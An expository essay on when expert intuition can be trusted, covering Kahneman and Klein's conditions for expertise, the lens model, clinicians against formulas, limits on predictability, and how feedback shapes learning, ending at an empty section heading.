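# Kind and wicked learning environments, and when expert judgment can be validated

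## When professional intuition deserves trust

Expert intuition is the ability of an experienced person to make a judgment quickly, without consciously working through the evidence and often without being able to explain the result. Much of the psychological research on it concerns when other people should act on such judgments. The usual answer is that it depends on the conditions in which the expert learned. Skill grows where the same signs reliably come before the same outcomes, and where the learner gets plenty of practice and prompt, accurate feedback on mistakes. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment "kind" when experience in it teaches the right lessons and "wicked" when it teaches the wrong ones. How an outsider can check a judgment, whoever or whatever made it, is a separate question.

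Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. The researchers Crandall and Getchell-Reiter went through particular incidents with them and identified a range of signs, some of them absent from the nursing and medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and Gamblian later confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and built a training programme on them.

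Daniel Kahneman's own experience is the other case. In 1955 he was serving in the Israeli army's psychological research unit, where he assessed candidates for officer training through field tests and a personal interview. After each assessment, he felt strongly that he knew the man and how he would do in training and eventually in combat. According to the Davidson Institute's *Daniel Kahneman psychologist who transformed economic thinking*, the psychologists met the staff of the officer school once a month to hear how their predictions had fared, and were always told that their ability to predict was "negligible". Kahneman remained just as confident about the next candidate. He coined the term "illusion of validity" for having more confidence in a judgment than its accuracy justifies.

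The evidence about Kahneman's predictions is stronger than the evidence about the nurses' skill. His predictions were scored against what happened, whereas the evidence about the nurses comes from incidents they remembered, and Kahneman and Klein don't report how many babies a nurse suspected were ill but turned out to be well. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, ran a similar study on a dangerous bowel disease of newborns, and she did ask about wrong hunches and missed cases as well as correct ones. She also found knowledge that the textbooks lacked, but was surprised to find few differences between 14 nurses who averaged ten years in intensive care and five who averaged two. She suggests that two years may be enough to learn the job. Interviews about remembered cases may also fail to detect a difference in accuracy, since nobody scored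 the hunches against a full series of babies. Such studies are good evidence that useful signs exist, but much weaker evidence of how often the nurses are right.

### Two research traditions

The nurse study belongs to naturalistic decision making, a school that grew out of research on chess and that observes and interviews experienced people in their own line of work. Adriaan de Groot showed in the 1940s that grandmasters quickly see the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never consider the best ones. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight, which take about a decade of serious play to learn. Simon later generalised this into a definition that Kahneman and Klein both endorse. A cue in the situation brings up information from the expert's memory, and that information is the answer: "Intuition is nothing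 more and nothing less than recognition." On this view a nurse sees that a baby is ill in much the same way as she sees that a friend is tired. The definition makes intuition less mysterious, and it also limits it to situations that contain something to recognise, which the expert must have met before.

Kahneman belongs to the rival heuristics and biases school, which grew out of suspicion of experts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at forecasting outcomes such as academic success and reoffending. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every comparison. Goldberg showed in 1970 how much of the formulas' advantage comes from human inconsistency. He had 29 clinicians judge from personality tests whether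 patients were psychotic or neurotic, fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgments, and then tested both on new cases. The model was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it was based on, because it always gave the same answer to the same facts.

Kahneman read Meehl's book during his army service, and it helped him understand the officer assessments. In their first study together, in 1969, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked expert methodologists how large a sample they would choose for various experiments. The group's intuitive choices broke rules they knew, even though two of the participants had written statistics textbooks. Much of the later work in this school deals with heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work well but sometimes produce large errors in a predictable direction.

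The two schools disagreed partly about how to measure expertise. Naturalistic researchers usually count someone as an expert if colleagues agree and the person's record supports them. Researchers on biases prefer a much harder test, comparing the professional with a model that makes the best possible use of the same information. A clinician who outperforms every novice but does worse than a formula would therefore pass only the first test, even if both schools agreed on the facts. The schools also disagreed about whether experienced people show the biases found in artificial experiments. Klein (1997) argued in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, a report for the US Army, that they do not. Twelve years later, he and Kahneman wrote that it is a caricature to see those biases as a product of the laboratory, citing large effects of anchoring (the influence of a number one happens to have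 heard first) in courtrooms and property deals.

### How recognition produces a decision

Klein's account of expert decisions came from studying firefighters. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers, who averaged 23 years of service, about difficult incidents. They identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. At 127 of these, the officers recognised a familiar type of situation and took the usual action for it, without comparing options. The researchers had expected them to save effort by comparing just two. The officers deliberately contrasted alternatives at 18 points, eight of them during a week-long fire at an oil pumping station that was unlike anything the local crews had handled.

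From these interviews came the recognition-primed decision model. It runs as follows:

1. The commander sizes up the situation and recognises it as typical of something. With the recognition come the cues worth watching, an expectation of what will happen next, a sense of which goals are reasonable, and a typical reaction.
2. If the situation is unclear, or events violate the expectation, he stops to work out what is going on, often by looking for the story that best explains what he sees.
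3. He imagines carrying out the typical reaction in this particular place. If it works in his imagination, he does it at once.
4. If he spots a flaw, he tries to repair the plan. If he cannot, he drops it, takes the next most typical reaction and imagines that one.

One of the incidents illustrates the last two steps. A semi-conscious woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was dangling from the supports of a sign, with two firefighters holding on to her. The officer first considered the standard rescue harness, but it straps on from the front. She was face down, and turning her would have endangered her and the crew. He rejected the next standard device for the same reason. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to a ladder, which fastens easily from behind, and he ordered it brought out. All this took less than a minute. But the belt is sized for a sturdy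 firefighter in a protective coat, and the woman slipped through it into the arms of a ladder crew below. Only afterwards did the officer realize that a plain rope tied to her wrists would have been better. People who use this method take the first option that looks workable, so they can miss a better one that doesn't come to mind.

The second step explains some stories about a sixth sense. A fire officer led his men into a burning house and directed water at what seemed to be the seat of the fire, with little effect. The house was growing intensely hot and very quiet. Without knowing why, he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement. Klein and colleagues think the cue was a mismatch among the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

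The researchers in the fire study examined how commanders decide, not whether their decisions were correct, and they acknowledge this limit. They found errors of judgment in some incidents. Chess offers better evidence on whether first ideas are good, because strong players can grade the moves. In an experiment that Klein describes, 16 skilled players each looked at four positions and said aloud the first move that occurred to them. Grandmasters had judged 20 of the 124 legal moves (16%) to be worth playing. Of the players' 64 first moves, 41 (64%) were among those 20.

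### What Kahneman and Klein agreed on

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out to map their disagreement about expert intuition and found that they agreed most of the time. They concluded that the safe way to estimate how good an intuitive judgment is likely to be is to examine the environment and the judge's chance to learn it. The environment must have stable relations between identifiable cues and the events that follow. A building about to collapse very probably gives early signs, but publicly available information that would predict a share price very probably does not exist, because the price would already reflect it. The judge must have had the chance to learn those relations through long practice and feedback that is "rapid and unequivocal". Kahneman and Klein think the long-range political forecasters studied by Philip Tetlock fail because the events are too complex to forecast, whereas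 a firefighter facing his first burning skyscraper may never have had the chance to learn. Misleading feedback can also do harm, as with the physician in Robin Hogarth's book whose typhoid diagnoses came true because he carried the disease from patient to patient on his unwashed hands.

Kahneman and Klein did not settle how regular a situation must be before an expert's intuition deserves trust. In an interview with the consulting firm McKinsey, Klein said that most corporate decisions are not highly regular but have enough structure to make an executive's intuition worth hearing. Kahneman was warier, and would trust experts mainly on kinds of problems they had dealt with many times, as surgeons have with routine operations. They also disagreed about when checklists are most useful. Klein wanted them for repetitive, predictable tasks such as preparing an aircraft for take-off, while Kahneman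 thought they were most needed in unpredictable situations, to curb overconfidence.

They agree without reservation that a judge's own feeling of certainty is a poor guide. An intuition comes to mind as a single answer, with no sign of whether it came from long experience or a shortcut. The person's confidence then depends largely on whether the evidence is coherent, and hardly at all on how good it is. Kahneman told McKinsey that people who can build a simple, coherent story will feel confident however poorly it is grounded. In *The "Lesson I Have Learned" Mindset*, the journalist David Epstein describes an early demonstration. Kahneman and Tversky gave psychology students a sketch of an imaginary graduate student who was tidy, very intelligent and fond of corny puns, and asked how likely he was to be in each of nine fields. People tend to make such predictions by matching the details to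 a story they already have in mind, and they ignore both the reliability of the details and the statistics.

More consistent evidence can be less predictive. Suppose that two cues each correlate with the outcome at *r* (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) and with each other at *c*. The best weighted combination of the two then correlates with the outcome at *r*√(2/(1+*c*)). If *r* is 0.3, the combined correlation is 0.42 for two unrelated cues but 0.31 for two that nearly duplicate each other (*c* = 0.9), which is hardly better than one cue alone. Yet the near-duplicates will almost always agree, so the judge will feel surer with the worse evidence. An interviewer who sees the same self-assurance in the field test and in the interview is in roughly this position.

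Klein reports that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually decline to judge matters outside their competence and know who would be better placed to answer. They work with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, so they have had some practice at recognizing their own limits. An outsider still has to find out what kind of environment they learned in before relying on their sense of those limits.

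### Checkability

That a judge had good conditions for learning is indirect evidence about any one decision. Direct evidence comes from checking the decision itself, and decisions differ a great deal in how far they allow it. Checkability is how cheaply, quickly and reliably someone can establish whether a decision was right. It has three parts:

- **Cost of checking:** the money, labour and expertise that it takes to find out.
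- **Delay of feedback:** the time between the decision and the moment when its result can be known.
- **Ground truth:** the correct answer against which to score the decision, where one exists.

A nurse's suspicion of infection does well on all three, since a blood test gives an answer soon after. The officer assessments did worse. The result came only after candidates had gone on to the school, somebody had to keep records and compare them, and performance at the school was a stand-in for performance in combat, which the psychologists also believed they could predict. But the assessments could still be checked, and the check exposed the illusion, so a judgment can be both poor and checkable. The rescue at the overpass is harder to score than either. Everyone could see within minutes that the woman was safe, but her safety owed more to the crew below than to the belt, and nobody can rerun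 the rescue with a rope. Klein says that naturalistic research in general concentrates on tasks without a right answer, and so uses experts' strategies as the standard.

AI makes this a practical matter, because organisations can now hand over judgments that until recently only professionals made, and someone has to choose which to hand over first. Kahneman and Klein were writing about simpler algorithms, such as those that had largely taken over the approval of personal loans from loan officers. They list a reliable, measurable criterion and a body of similar cases among the requirements for building one. They also insist that people keep supervising any algorithm that replaces human judgment, and warn that this is difficult because operators become passive and less vigilant once a machine is in charge, a tendency known as automation bias. Even an alert supervisor can catch only detectable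 errors, so whoever chooses has a reason to begin with decisions whose errors can be discovered soon and with little harm, and to ask how anyone would discover the machine's errors in each of the others.

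## Whether the environment offers cues that predict

Kahneman and Klein use "validity" for the regularity that an expert's environment must have. It is a property of the environment and doesn't depend on the person's skill. An environment has high validity if there are "stable relationships between objectively identifiable cues and subsequent events", or between cues and the outcomes of possible actions.

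"Objectively identifiable" means that someone must be able to specify the cue in principle, though the expert need not be able to, just as a child can tell a dog from a cat without knowing how. "Stable" matters because a relation that held while the expert was learning is useless if it has since changed. The part about actions covers tasks such as chess, where the player needs to know which move tends to lead to a good outcome. Kahneman and Klein rate the validity of medicine and firefighting as "fairly high".

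### Uncertain but regular

A valid environment can still be very uncertain. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples, where the best moves reliably improve the chances of success without guaranteeing it.

Suppose a poker player has four cards of one suit, with one more card to come. Nine of the 46 cards she hasn't seen would complete her flush, so her chance is 9/46, or about 20%. She must pay 20 to stay in for a pot of 100, which the flush would win. On average she gains 0.196 × 100 − 0.804 × 20, or about 3.5 per hand. She will lose about four such hands out of five, but paying is the right decision every time. Poker has many regularities a player can learn, but they don't let her know which card comes next.

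Kahneman and Klein call environments at the other end zero-validity, meaning that outcomes are effectively unpredictable. Their examples are the future prices of individual shares and long-range political forecasts. Share prices already reflect public information because traders compete to use it. If some published figure reliably came a month before a 10% rise, traders who noticed would buy at once and push the price up until there was no rise left to predict. The warning signs in a burning building, by contrast, stay just as informative however many firefighters learn them.

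This argument covers only public information. A director who knows of an unannounced takeover has an excellent cue. The argument also doesn't imply that companies are unpredictable. An analyst may forecast a firm's profits well and still have no idea whether its shares are cheap, because the price already reflects other people's forecasts.

When many people are trying, one person's good record is weak evidence that the environment offers valid cues. If 1,000 fund managers each had an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 would beat it five years in a row. Kahneman and Klein expect such lucky people to develop an illusion of skill, and they call finance a rich source of examples.

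### Measuring validity with the lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured judgment as looking at the world through a lens made of cues. The judge cannot see the outcome itself, only signs of it. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the mathematical version that researchers have used since the 1960s. It needs a set of cases in which someone has recorded the cues, the judge's judgments and the actual outcomes. The researcher then fits two linear regressions, which are weighted sums of the cues. One uses the weights that best reproduce the outcomes, and the other uses the weights that best reproduce the judgments. The judge's accuracy is then

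*r* = *G*·*R*ₑ·*R*ₛ + *C*·√(1−*R*ₑ²)·√(1−*R*ₛ²)

where all five quantities are correlations:

- *r* is the judge's achievement, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- *R*ₑ is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that fits them best. It is the nearest thing to environment validity expressed as a number.
- *R*ₛ is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum that fits them best. It is 1 for someone who applies the same weights every time.
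- *G* is matching, the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high when the judge gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
- *C* is the correlation between the two sets of leftovers, meaning the parts of the outcomes and of the judgments that the weighted sums miss. It rises above 0 if the judge uses a valid cue that the researcher left out, or combines the cues in some valid way that a weighted sum cannot express.

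The formula comes from splitting the outcomes into the part that the weighted sum predicts, which has size *R*ₑ, and a leftover of size √(1−*R*ₑ²), and splitting the judgments in the same way. The correlation between outcomes and judgments is then the sum of four products. Two of them are zero, because regression leftovers never correlate with a weighted sum of the same cues. The other two are the terms of the formula.

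A judge with *G* = 0.9, *R*ₛ = 0.8 and *C* = 0, in an environment where *R*ₑ = 0.6, has an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.43. The weighted sum that best reproduces this judge's judgments has the same imperfect weights but applies them consistently, so *R*ₛ rises to 1 and accuracy to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The best weights would also raise *G* to 1 and accuracy to 0.60, the most that any weighted sum of these cues can achieve. Inconsistency accounts for nearly two thirds of the gap between the judge and the best weighted sum, and the wrong weights account for the rest.

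The judge can make up some of this loss by knowing something that the researcher does not. If *C* were 0.2, the last term would add 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.10, and the judge would be almost as accurate as the model. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, showed that the model is more accurate than the judge whenever *G*·*R*ₑ·(1−*R*ₛ) is larger than the term containing *C*. In this example, the judge needs a *C* of about 0.23 to match the model.

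An accuracy of 0.43 is not enough to determine how regular the environment is, because the judge just described could achieve it, and so could a flawless judge in an environment where *R*ₑ is only 0.43. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently about how the stars affect behaviour. If the astrologer's *R*ₛ is 1 but *R*ₑ is 0, both terms of the equation are zero, and so is the accuracy.

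### Clinicians against formulas

Comparisons of experts with formulas are the largest body of evidence on how these quantities work out in practice. Paul Meehl's 1954 review started a long series of them. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl wrote that the later studies overwhelmingly came out the same way.

Clinicians and formulas are often equally accurate. In 2000 Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier research) of 136 studies, most of them from clinical psychology and medicine. Kahneman and Klein report that the formula was more accurate in 63 studies, the clinician was more accurate in eight, and there was no difference in 65. Formulas were most clearly better at predicting outcomes such as college grades, throat infections, suicide attempts, job turnover and the length of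 psychiatric hospital stays. So clinicians rarely beat the formula, but they lost to it in slightly less than half of the studies. Grove and colleagues left out outcomes that don't concern people, such as horse races and the weather, so their results have little bearing on those predictions.

Goldberg's study illustrates the lens model best because he published every term. He chose a task that should have suited the clinicians. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a long questionnaire that yields 11 scores. Clinical lore held that the pattern across the scores separates psychotic patients from neurotic ones, so adding up the scores should do badly. The 29 clinical psychologists rated 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The correlations with the patients' actual diagnoses were as follows:

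| Method of prediction | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best weighted sum of the 11 scores | 0.46 |
| Three scores added, two subtracted | 0.44 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Average rating of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 |
| Typical model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Least accurate clinician | 0.14 |

For the typical clinician, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₛ was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. The clinicians picked up something that a weighted sum misses, but it added only about 0.05 to their accuracy, less than they lost through inconsistency.

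Twenty-five of the 29 models beat the clinicians they copied. Researchers call this effect bootstrapping because the improvement comes entirely from the judge's own judgments. Goldberg used information about who was really psychotic only to score the models. When he built models on a tenth of the patients and compared them with the clinicians on the rest, 72% of the models still did better.

Bootstrapping raised the typical clinician's accuracy only slightly, though, from 0.28 to 0.31. Averaging all 29 clinicians' ratings raised it to 0.35, because their individual inconsistencies cancelled out. That left none for a model to remove, and a model of the average scored slightly lower than the average itself. But having 29 people rate every patient takes a lot of work. In one of the seven clinics, the typical clinician was more accurate than the model (0.20 versus 0.13), which a larger *C* (0.19)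 explains.

The ceiling of 0.46 may also be too low. The ground truth was a diagnosis, which is a human judgment and contains errors. It had only two values, while Goldberg's method required the ratings to follow a bell curve, so even a clinician who ranked every psychotic patient above every neurotic one would have scored only about 0.8. An *R*ₑ calculated from a poor record of outcomes will make the environment look less regular than it is.

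Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, raise the same objection to the pooled research, arguing that earlier meta-analyses failed to correct properly for measurement error and for outcomes reduced to two categories. The largest of those is Karelaia and Hogarth's. Their working paper covers 259 environments from 78 papers and almost 320,000 judgments, while the version published in 2008 covers 249 environments from 86 papers. In the working paper, average achievement was 0.55, and the averages for *R*ₑ, *G* and *R*ₛ were 0.79, 0.81 and 0.80. Replacing the judges with models of their own judgments would have raised average achievement to 0.64.

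An *R*ₑ of 0.79 is far above Goldberg's 0.46, but it should not be taken as typical of professional life. About four fifths of the environments were laboratory tasks, many with only two or three cues whose relation to the outcome the experimenter had built in. Karelaia and Hogarth call it "patently" false to treat their environments as a random sample.

Exact weights matter less than one might expect. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* describes predictions of how professors would later rate graduate students. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated 0.48 with those ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee. Equal weights even did better than weights estimated on half of the students and tested on the other half, presumably because estimates from a small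 group fit its quirks as well as its regularities. Goldberg's crude formula, which adds three scores and subtracts two, is another example. Most of the skill lies in knowing which cues to use and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and people can know this even when they are bad at combining the cues.

### Why formulas win at both extremes

Kahneman and Klein note that nobody has produced a "smoking gun" case in which clinicians missed a highly valid cue that the formula used, so they do not read these results as evidence that experts are inept. People generally find simple, valid cues if they have enough experience and rapid feedback that isn't misleading. In Kahneman and Klein's view, formulas clearly outperform people when validity is very low, because weak regularities are hard to notice and apply consistently, and when validity is very high, because people know what to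 do but occasionally fail to do it.

By Goldberg's formula, a judge's inconsistency reduces accuracy by *G*·*R*ₑ·(1−*R*ₛ). If *G* and *R*ₛ stay the same, this loss shrinks as the environment becomes less predictable, because there is less accuracy to lose. Consistent with this, Karelaia and Hogarth found that replacing judges with models of their own judgments helped more in predictable environments. So if formulas have a larger advantage over people where validity is low, people must be getting worse there in some other way.

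Outside the laboratory, people seem to judge less consistently when the cues are weak. Karelaia and Hogarth found a correlation of 0.52 between consistency and predictability in 45 environments from field studies, but no relation in laboratory studies. People may also fail to find the cues, which would lower *G*, the match between their weights and the best ones. Suppose that predictability (*R*ₑ) is 0.3, and that the judge's *G* is 0.6 and consistency (*R*ₛ) is 0.5. The judge's accuracy is then 0.09, while a model of the judge reaches 0.18 and the best formula reaches 0.30. To reach 0.30, the formula has to come from records of outcomes, since a model of the judge copies the judge's wrong weights. Even 0.30 is poor. Kahneman and Klein stress that the formulas in this research were often wrong, just less often than the clinicians. If validity is exactly zero, the formula's accuracy is also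 zero.

Kahneman and Klein give personal loan decisions as an example of low validity. Few borrowers default, so a loan officer sees little of the outcome that matters most. A formula using objective facts about the applicant made these decisions faster and cheaper. Kahneman and Klein also considered it fairer because it excluded the officer's impressions.

At the high end, their example is the automatic transport systems in airports. A human driver would know what to do at every station. If the driver's attention lapsed once in a thousand stops, the correlation between correct and actual behaviour would barely fall, but passengers would still prefer the automatic system. They care about how often lapses happen and how serious each one is, so correlation is the wrong measure here.

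### How far validity depends on the predictor

*R*ₑ has a serious flaw as a measure of an environment. It is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues that somebody chose to record, so adding a good cue or using a more flexible model can raise it even if the environment stays the same. Kahneman and Klein define validity as a property of the environment, but any measurement of it also depends on the list of cues, the method and the number of cases.

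Lens-model research suggests that researchers do leave out some cues. Some studies gave judges the cues as numbers, while others had judges find and assess the cues themselves. Among the environments with more than three cues, judges who gathered their own averaged 0.62, against 0.46 for those who received them. Across all environments, *C* was also higher when judges found their own cues (0.13 against 0.03), and Karelaia and Hogarth infer that the judges were using information that the researchers had not put into their models. Similarly, anyone who had measured validity for the neonatal nurses using only the signs of infection in the textbooks would have underestimated it, because the nurses also used unpublished signs.

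People can also overlook regularities. Kahneman and Klein cite Michael Lewis's account of baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn but still paid too little attention to important variables and too much to a player's looks. This fits poorly with their remark that people normally find valid cues where they exist.

In a starker example from machine learning, *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning* (Poplin et al., 2018) describes a neural network trained on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. When tested on a randomly chosen man and woman it had not seen before, the network gave the man the higher score for being male about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eye doctors had not thought that these photographs showed a patient's sex. For judging sex, the environment had a validity close to zero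 for a person looking at the photographs, but a very high validity for the network. A doctor can check the network's answer against the patient's record, but not by looking at the photograph.

The most direct test of how far better methods can improve prediction is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*. The data covered 4,242 families from a long-running study of American children born around 2000, with 12,942 variables on each family collected from the child's birth to age nine. The organisers asked researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), and whether the family had suffered material hardship, been evicted, or had a parent lose a job or enter job training. Participants saw the true outcomes for half of the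 families and had to predict the rest, so nobody could succeed by fitting quirks of the half they had seen. The 160 teams that submitted valid entries used a wide range of statistical and machine-learning methods.

The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in hardship and about 5% in the other four outcomes, which correspond to correlations of roughly 0.45 and 0.22. They were only slightly better than a simple regression on four variables picked by a specialist. The errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method, so nearly all entrants made poor predictions for some of the same children.

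This is good evidence that the low ceiling wasn't the fault of any one method, but weaker evidence that the environment lacks predictive cues. The teams had far more variables than families, which makes weak regularities very hard to tell from noise, and a much larger study might find some of them. The variables were also limited to what the survey had asked about. And the forecasts were made six years ahead; a prediction of grades made a month before the end of the school year would surely do better.

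Lundberg and colleagues (2024) investigated where the unpredictability came from in *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*. They interviewed 40 families from the same study and combined the interviews with a mathematical decomposition of prediction error. Part of the error is learning error, the distance between the prediction and the average outcome of everyone with the same recorded cues. More cases or a better method can reduce it. The rest is irreducible given those cues, because people with identical records can have different outcomes. Suppose two children have the same file at age nine, but at 15 one has a grade average of 3.8 and the other 2.4. The best possible prediction for both is 3.1, which is wrong by 0.7 each time. No algorithm can separate them without a new cue, and if the difference came from something that happened when they were 12, no survey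 at age nine could have recorded it. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that people should expect unpredictability in many tasks of this kind, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

A measured validity is therefore closer to a lower limit on predictability than an upper one, provided that the researcher measured it on new cases and the relation stays stable. It shows that the outcome can be predicted at least this well from these cues, this far ahead. How likely better prediction is depends on why the measured validity is low. Traders destroy any public regularity in share prices soon after they discover it, so a better predictor should expect only a temporary advantage. Nothing comparable removes the regularities in children's grades, so a new cue or a shorter horizon could help a good deal, although 160 teams have shown that a cleverer method on the same data probably won't. Long-range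 political forecasts are harder to judge, because the case for zero validity there rests largely on the failure of the people who have tried.

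## How practice and feedback turn regularity into skill

A regular environment has patterns a person can learn, but learning them takes practice. Beginners usually follow explicit rules slowly and with effort. A learner driver has to remember to check the blind spot, while an experienced driver does it without thinking. Larrick and Feiler describe this change from knowing a rule to acting on it automatically as the essential effect of long practice. Repetition also makes bad habits automatic, so learners need feedback on whether their judgments were right. The practice also has to stay difficult. Ordinary drivers stop improving after a while, and thousands of hours of commuting don't prepare them for a motor race.

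Early gains in skill can be quick. *Quality of care associated with number of cases seen* describes a test of 263 doctors in training at 11 Japanese hospitals, who answered questions about five imaginary patients. The quality of care in their answers rose rapidly with the number of real patients they had seen, up to 100 or 200, then tapered off. The test compared different doctors at one time, so it does not show how any of them improved.

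### How soon, how often and how clearly

Weather forecasters get unusually good feedback. They predict whether it will rain in the next 24 hours and find out a day later, and they repeat this daily for years with a consistent definition of rain. Larrick and Feiler cite a 1977 study by Murphy and Winkler in which it rained 90% of the time when forecasters gave a 90% chance. In many other kinds of judgment, people who say they are 90% sure are right only about 70% of the time.

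The speed of feedback matters partly because people forget which cues they relied on, and partly because they repeat the same mistake while they wait. A forecaster who predicts five years ahead may repeat an error for five years before the first result exposes it. A longer delay also gives other events more time to affect the outcome. Emergency doctors soon see how a patient responds, but they rarely learn what happened months later. Even if they did, later treatment and the patient's own behaviour would have influenced the result.

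Frequent feedback matters most where the cues are weak, because any single outcome may be luck. A daily forecast produces several hundred results a year, while an annual one produces perhaps 40 in a career. But people who get frequent feedback may react to every random fluctuation. Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991) suggest in *Learning From Feedback* that people might learn more from their average results over small blocks of decisions, where random errors partly cancel out, but they did not test the idea.

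Feedback also varies in clarity. It may show only that a judgment was wrong, or it may also show how far off it was and in which direction, or which step in the reasoning caused the error. A clinical psychologist may never learn whether a diagnosis was wrong, because there may never be conclusive proof of what the patient had.

### Why an outcome doesn't reveal its cause

Outcome feedback is information about what happened, while process feedback is information about what the person did well or badly in reaching the judgment. Hogarth and colleagues explain that outcome feedback is a poor substitute for process feedback because an outcome depends on the decision, how the world responds to it, and how someone scores the result. A student who gets a low grade can't tell from the grade alone whether the essay was weak or the teacher was strict.

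Luck makes outcomes even harder to interpret. *Learning to Make Decisions* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1989) reviews experiments in which people repeatedly predict which of two signals will appear. If one signal appears on 70% of trials, in random order, someone who always predicts it will be right 70% of the time. People tend instead to predict it on about 70% of trials and the other signal on the rest, which makes them right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Their feedback is immediate, frequent and clear about what happened, but it doesn't show that some misses are unavoidable, so people keep trying to avoid them.

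People who know a good rule do not always follow it. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people received a rule that gave the right answer 70% of the time. Those who were offered money for doing well abandoned the rule more readily than the others and did worse.

### How heavily errors are penalised

Hogarth and colleagues call an environment exacting if it punishes small errors heavily and lenient if it forgives them. They distinguish this from complexity, which is how hard it is to work out what to do. Threading a needle is simple but exacting, brain surgery is complex and exacting, and learning to drive in an empty field is complex but lenient.

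In their main experiment, 121 people played a computer game. On each turn the player saw a number, *W*, and had to answer with a number between 1 and 1,000. The computer worked out the correct answer, *D*, by multiplying *W* by 20, subtracting 1,020 and adding a small random disturbance. The correlation between *W* and *D* was 0.99, so the environment was almost perfectly regular. The player did not know the rule and did not see *D*. The only score was a number of points:

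points = 500 − *a* × (answer − *D*)²

The constant *a* sets how exacting the game is. The researchers assigned players at random to one of three values, and within each value paid half of them according to their points. Everyone played two rounds of 30 turns. To compare the groups fairly, the researchers measured how far each answer was from *D*, whatever the points. The results for the second round were:

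| Environment | *a* | Points for missing by 50 | Players with a positive average score | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.01 | 475 | 68% | 150 |
| Intermediate | 0.05 | 375 | 46% | 106 |
| Exacting | 0.50 | −750 | 5% | 161 |

Players in the intermediate environment performed best and explained the game best afterwards. Hogarth and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. If errors are barely penalized, good and bad answers get similar scores, so there is little to learn from. If errors are heavily penalized, nearly every score is bad, and people drop promising strategies along with hopeless ones. Players in the exacting environment did answer less consistently. The researchers model performance as proportional to *b*·*a*^λ − *c*·*a*, where *a* is how heavily errors are penalized and λ is between 0 and 1. The first term is the benefit of more informative scores,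 which grows more slowly as *a* rises. The second is the harm from discouraging scores, which grows at a constant rate, so performance rises to a peak and then falls. The formula is an illustration rather than a fitted law, and the study tested only three values of *a*, the fewest that could show a peak.

Their theory also predicted that rewards would strengthen both effects. Over the two rounds, payment reduced the average miss from 211 to 141 in the lenient environment and made no difference in the intermediate one. In the exacting environment, paid players did slightly worse, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Under a more gradual pay scale that gave even poor players something, payment had no effect on accuracy in the lenient or the exacting environment.

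Most players learned little. The correct answers averaged 380, with a standard deviation of about 140, so someone who ignored *W* and answered 380 every time would have missed by about 112 on average, almost as accurate as the best group in the table. The typical player did not master a rule with one cue, even with a nearly perfect regularity, instant feedback on every turn and 60 turns of practice.

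Clearer feedback made a much bigger difference than the size of the penalty. In the last experiment, the computer also showed the correct answer after each turn, and the average miss in the second round was about 40 in the lenient environment and 17 in the exacting one. Players in the exacting environment now did better than those in the lenient one, as the theory predicted they would once bad scores no longer misled them. But the researchers excluded 11 of the 90 players as outliers, ten of them from the exacting groups, which makes that comparison less reliable. The exclusions are much less likely to explain the improvement in the lenient groups, which lost only one player.

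Feedback can contain the correct answer and still be too obscure for people to learn from. In the first experiment, the computer displayed two numbers, A and B. Whenever the player's answer was too high, A was the correct answer, but the instructions said only that the numbers could be useful.

### Experience without improvement

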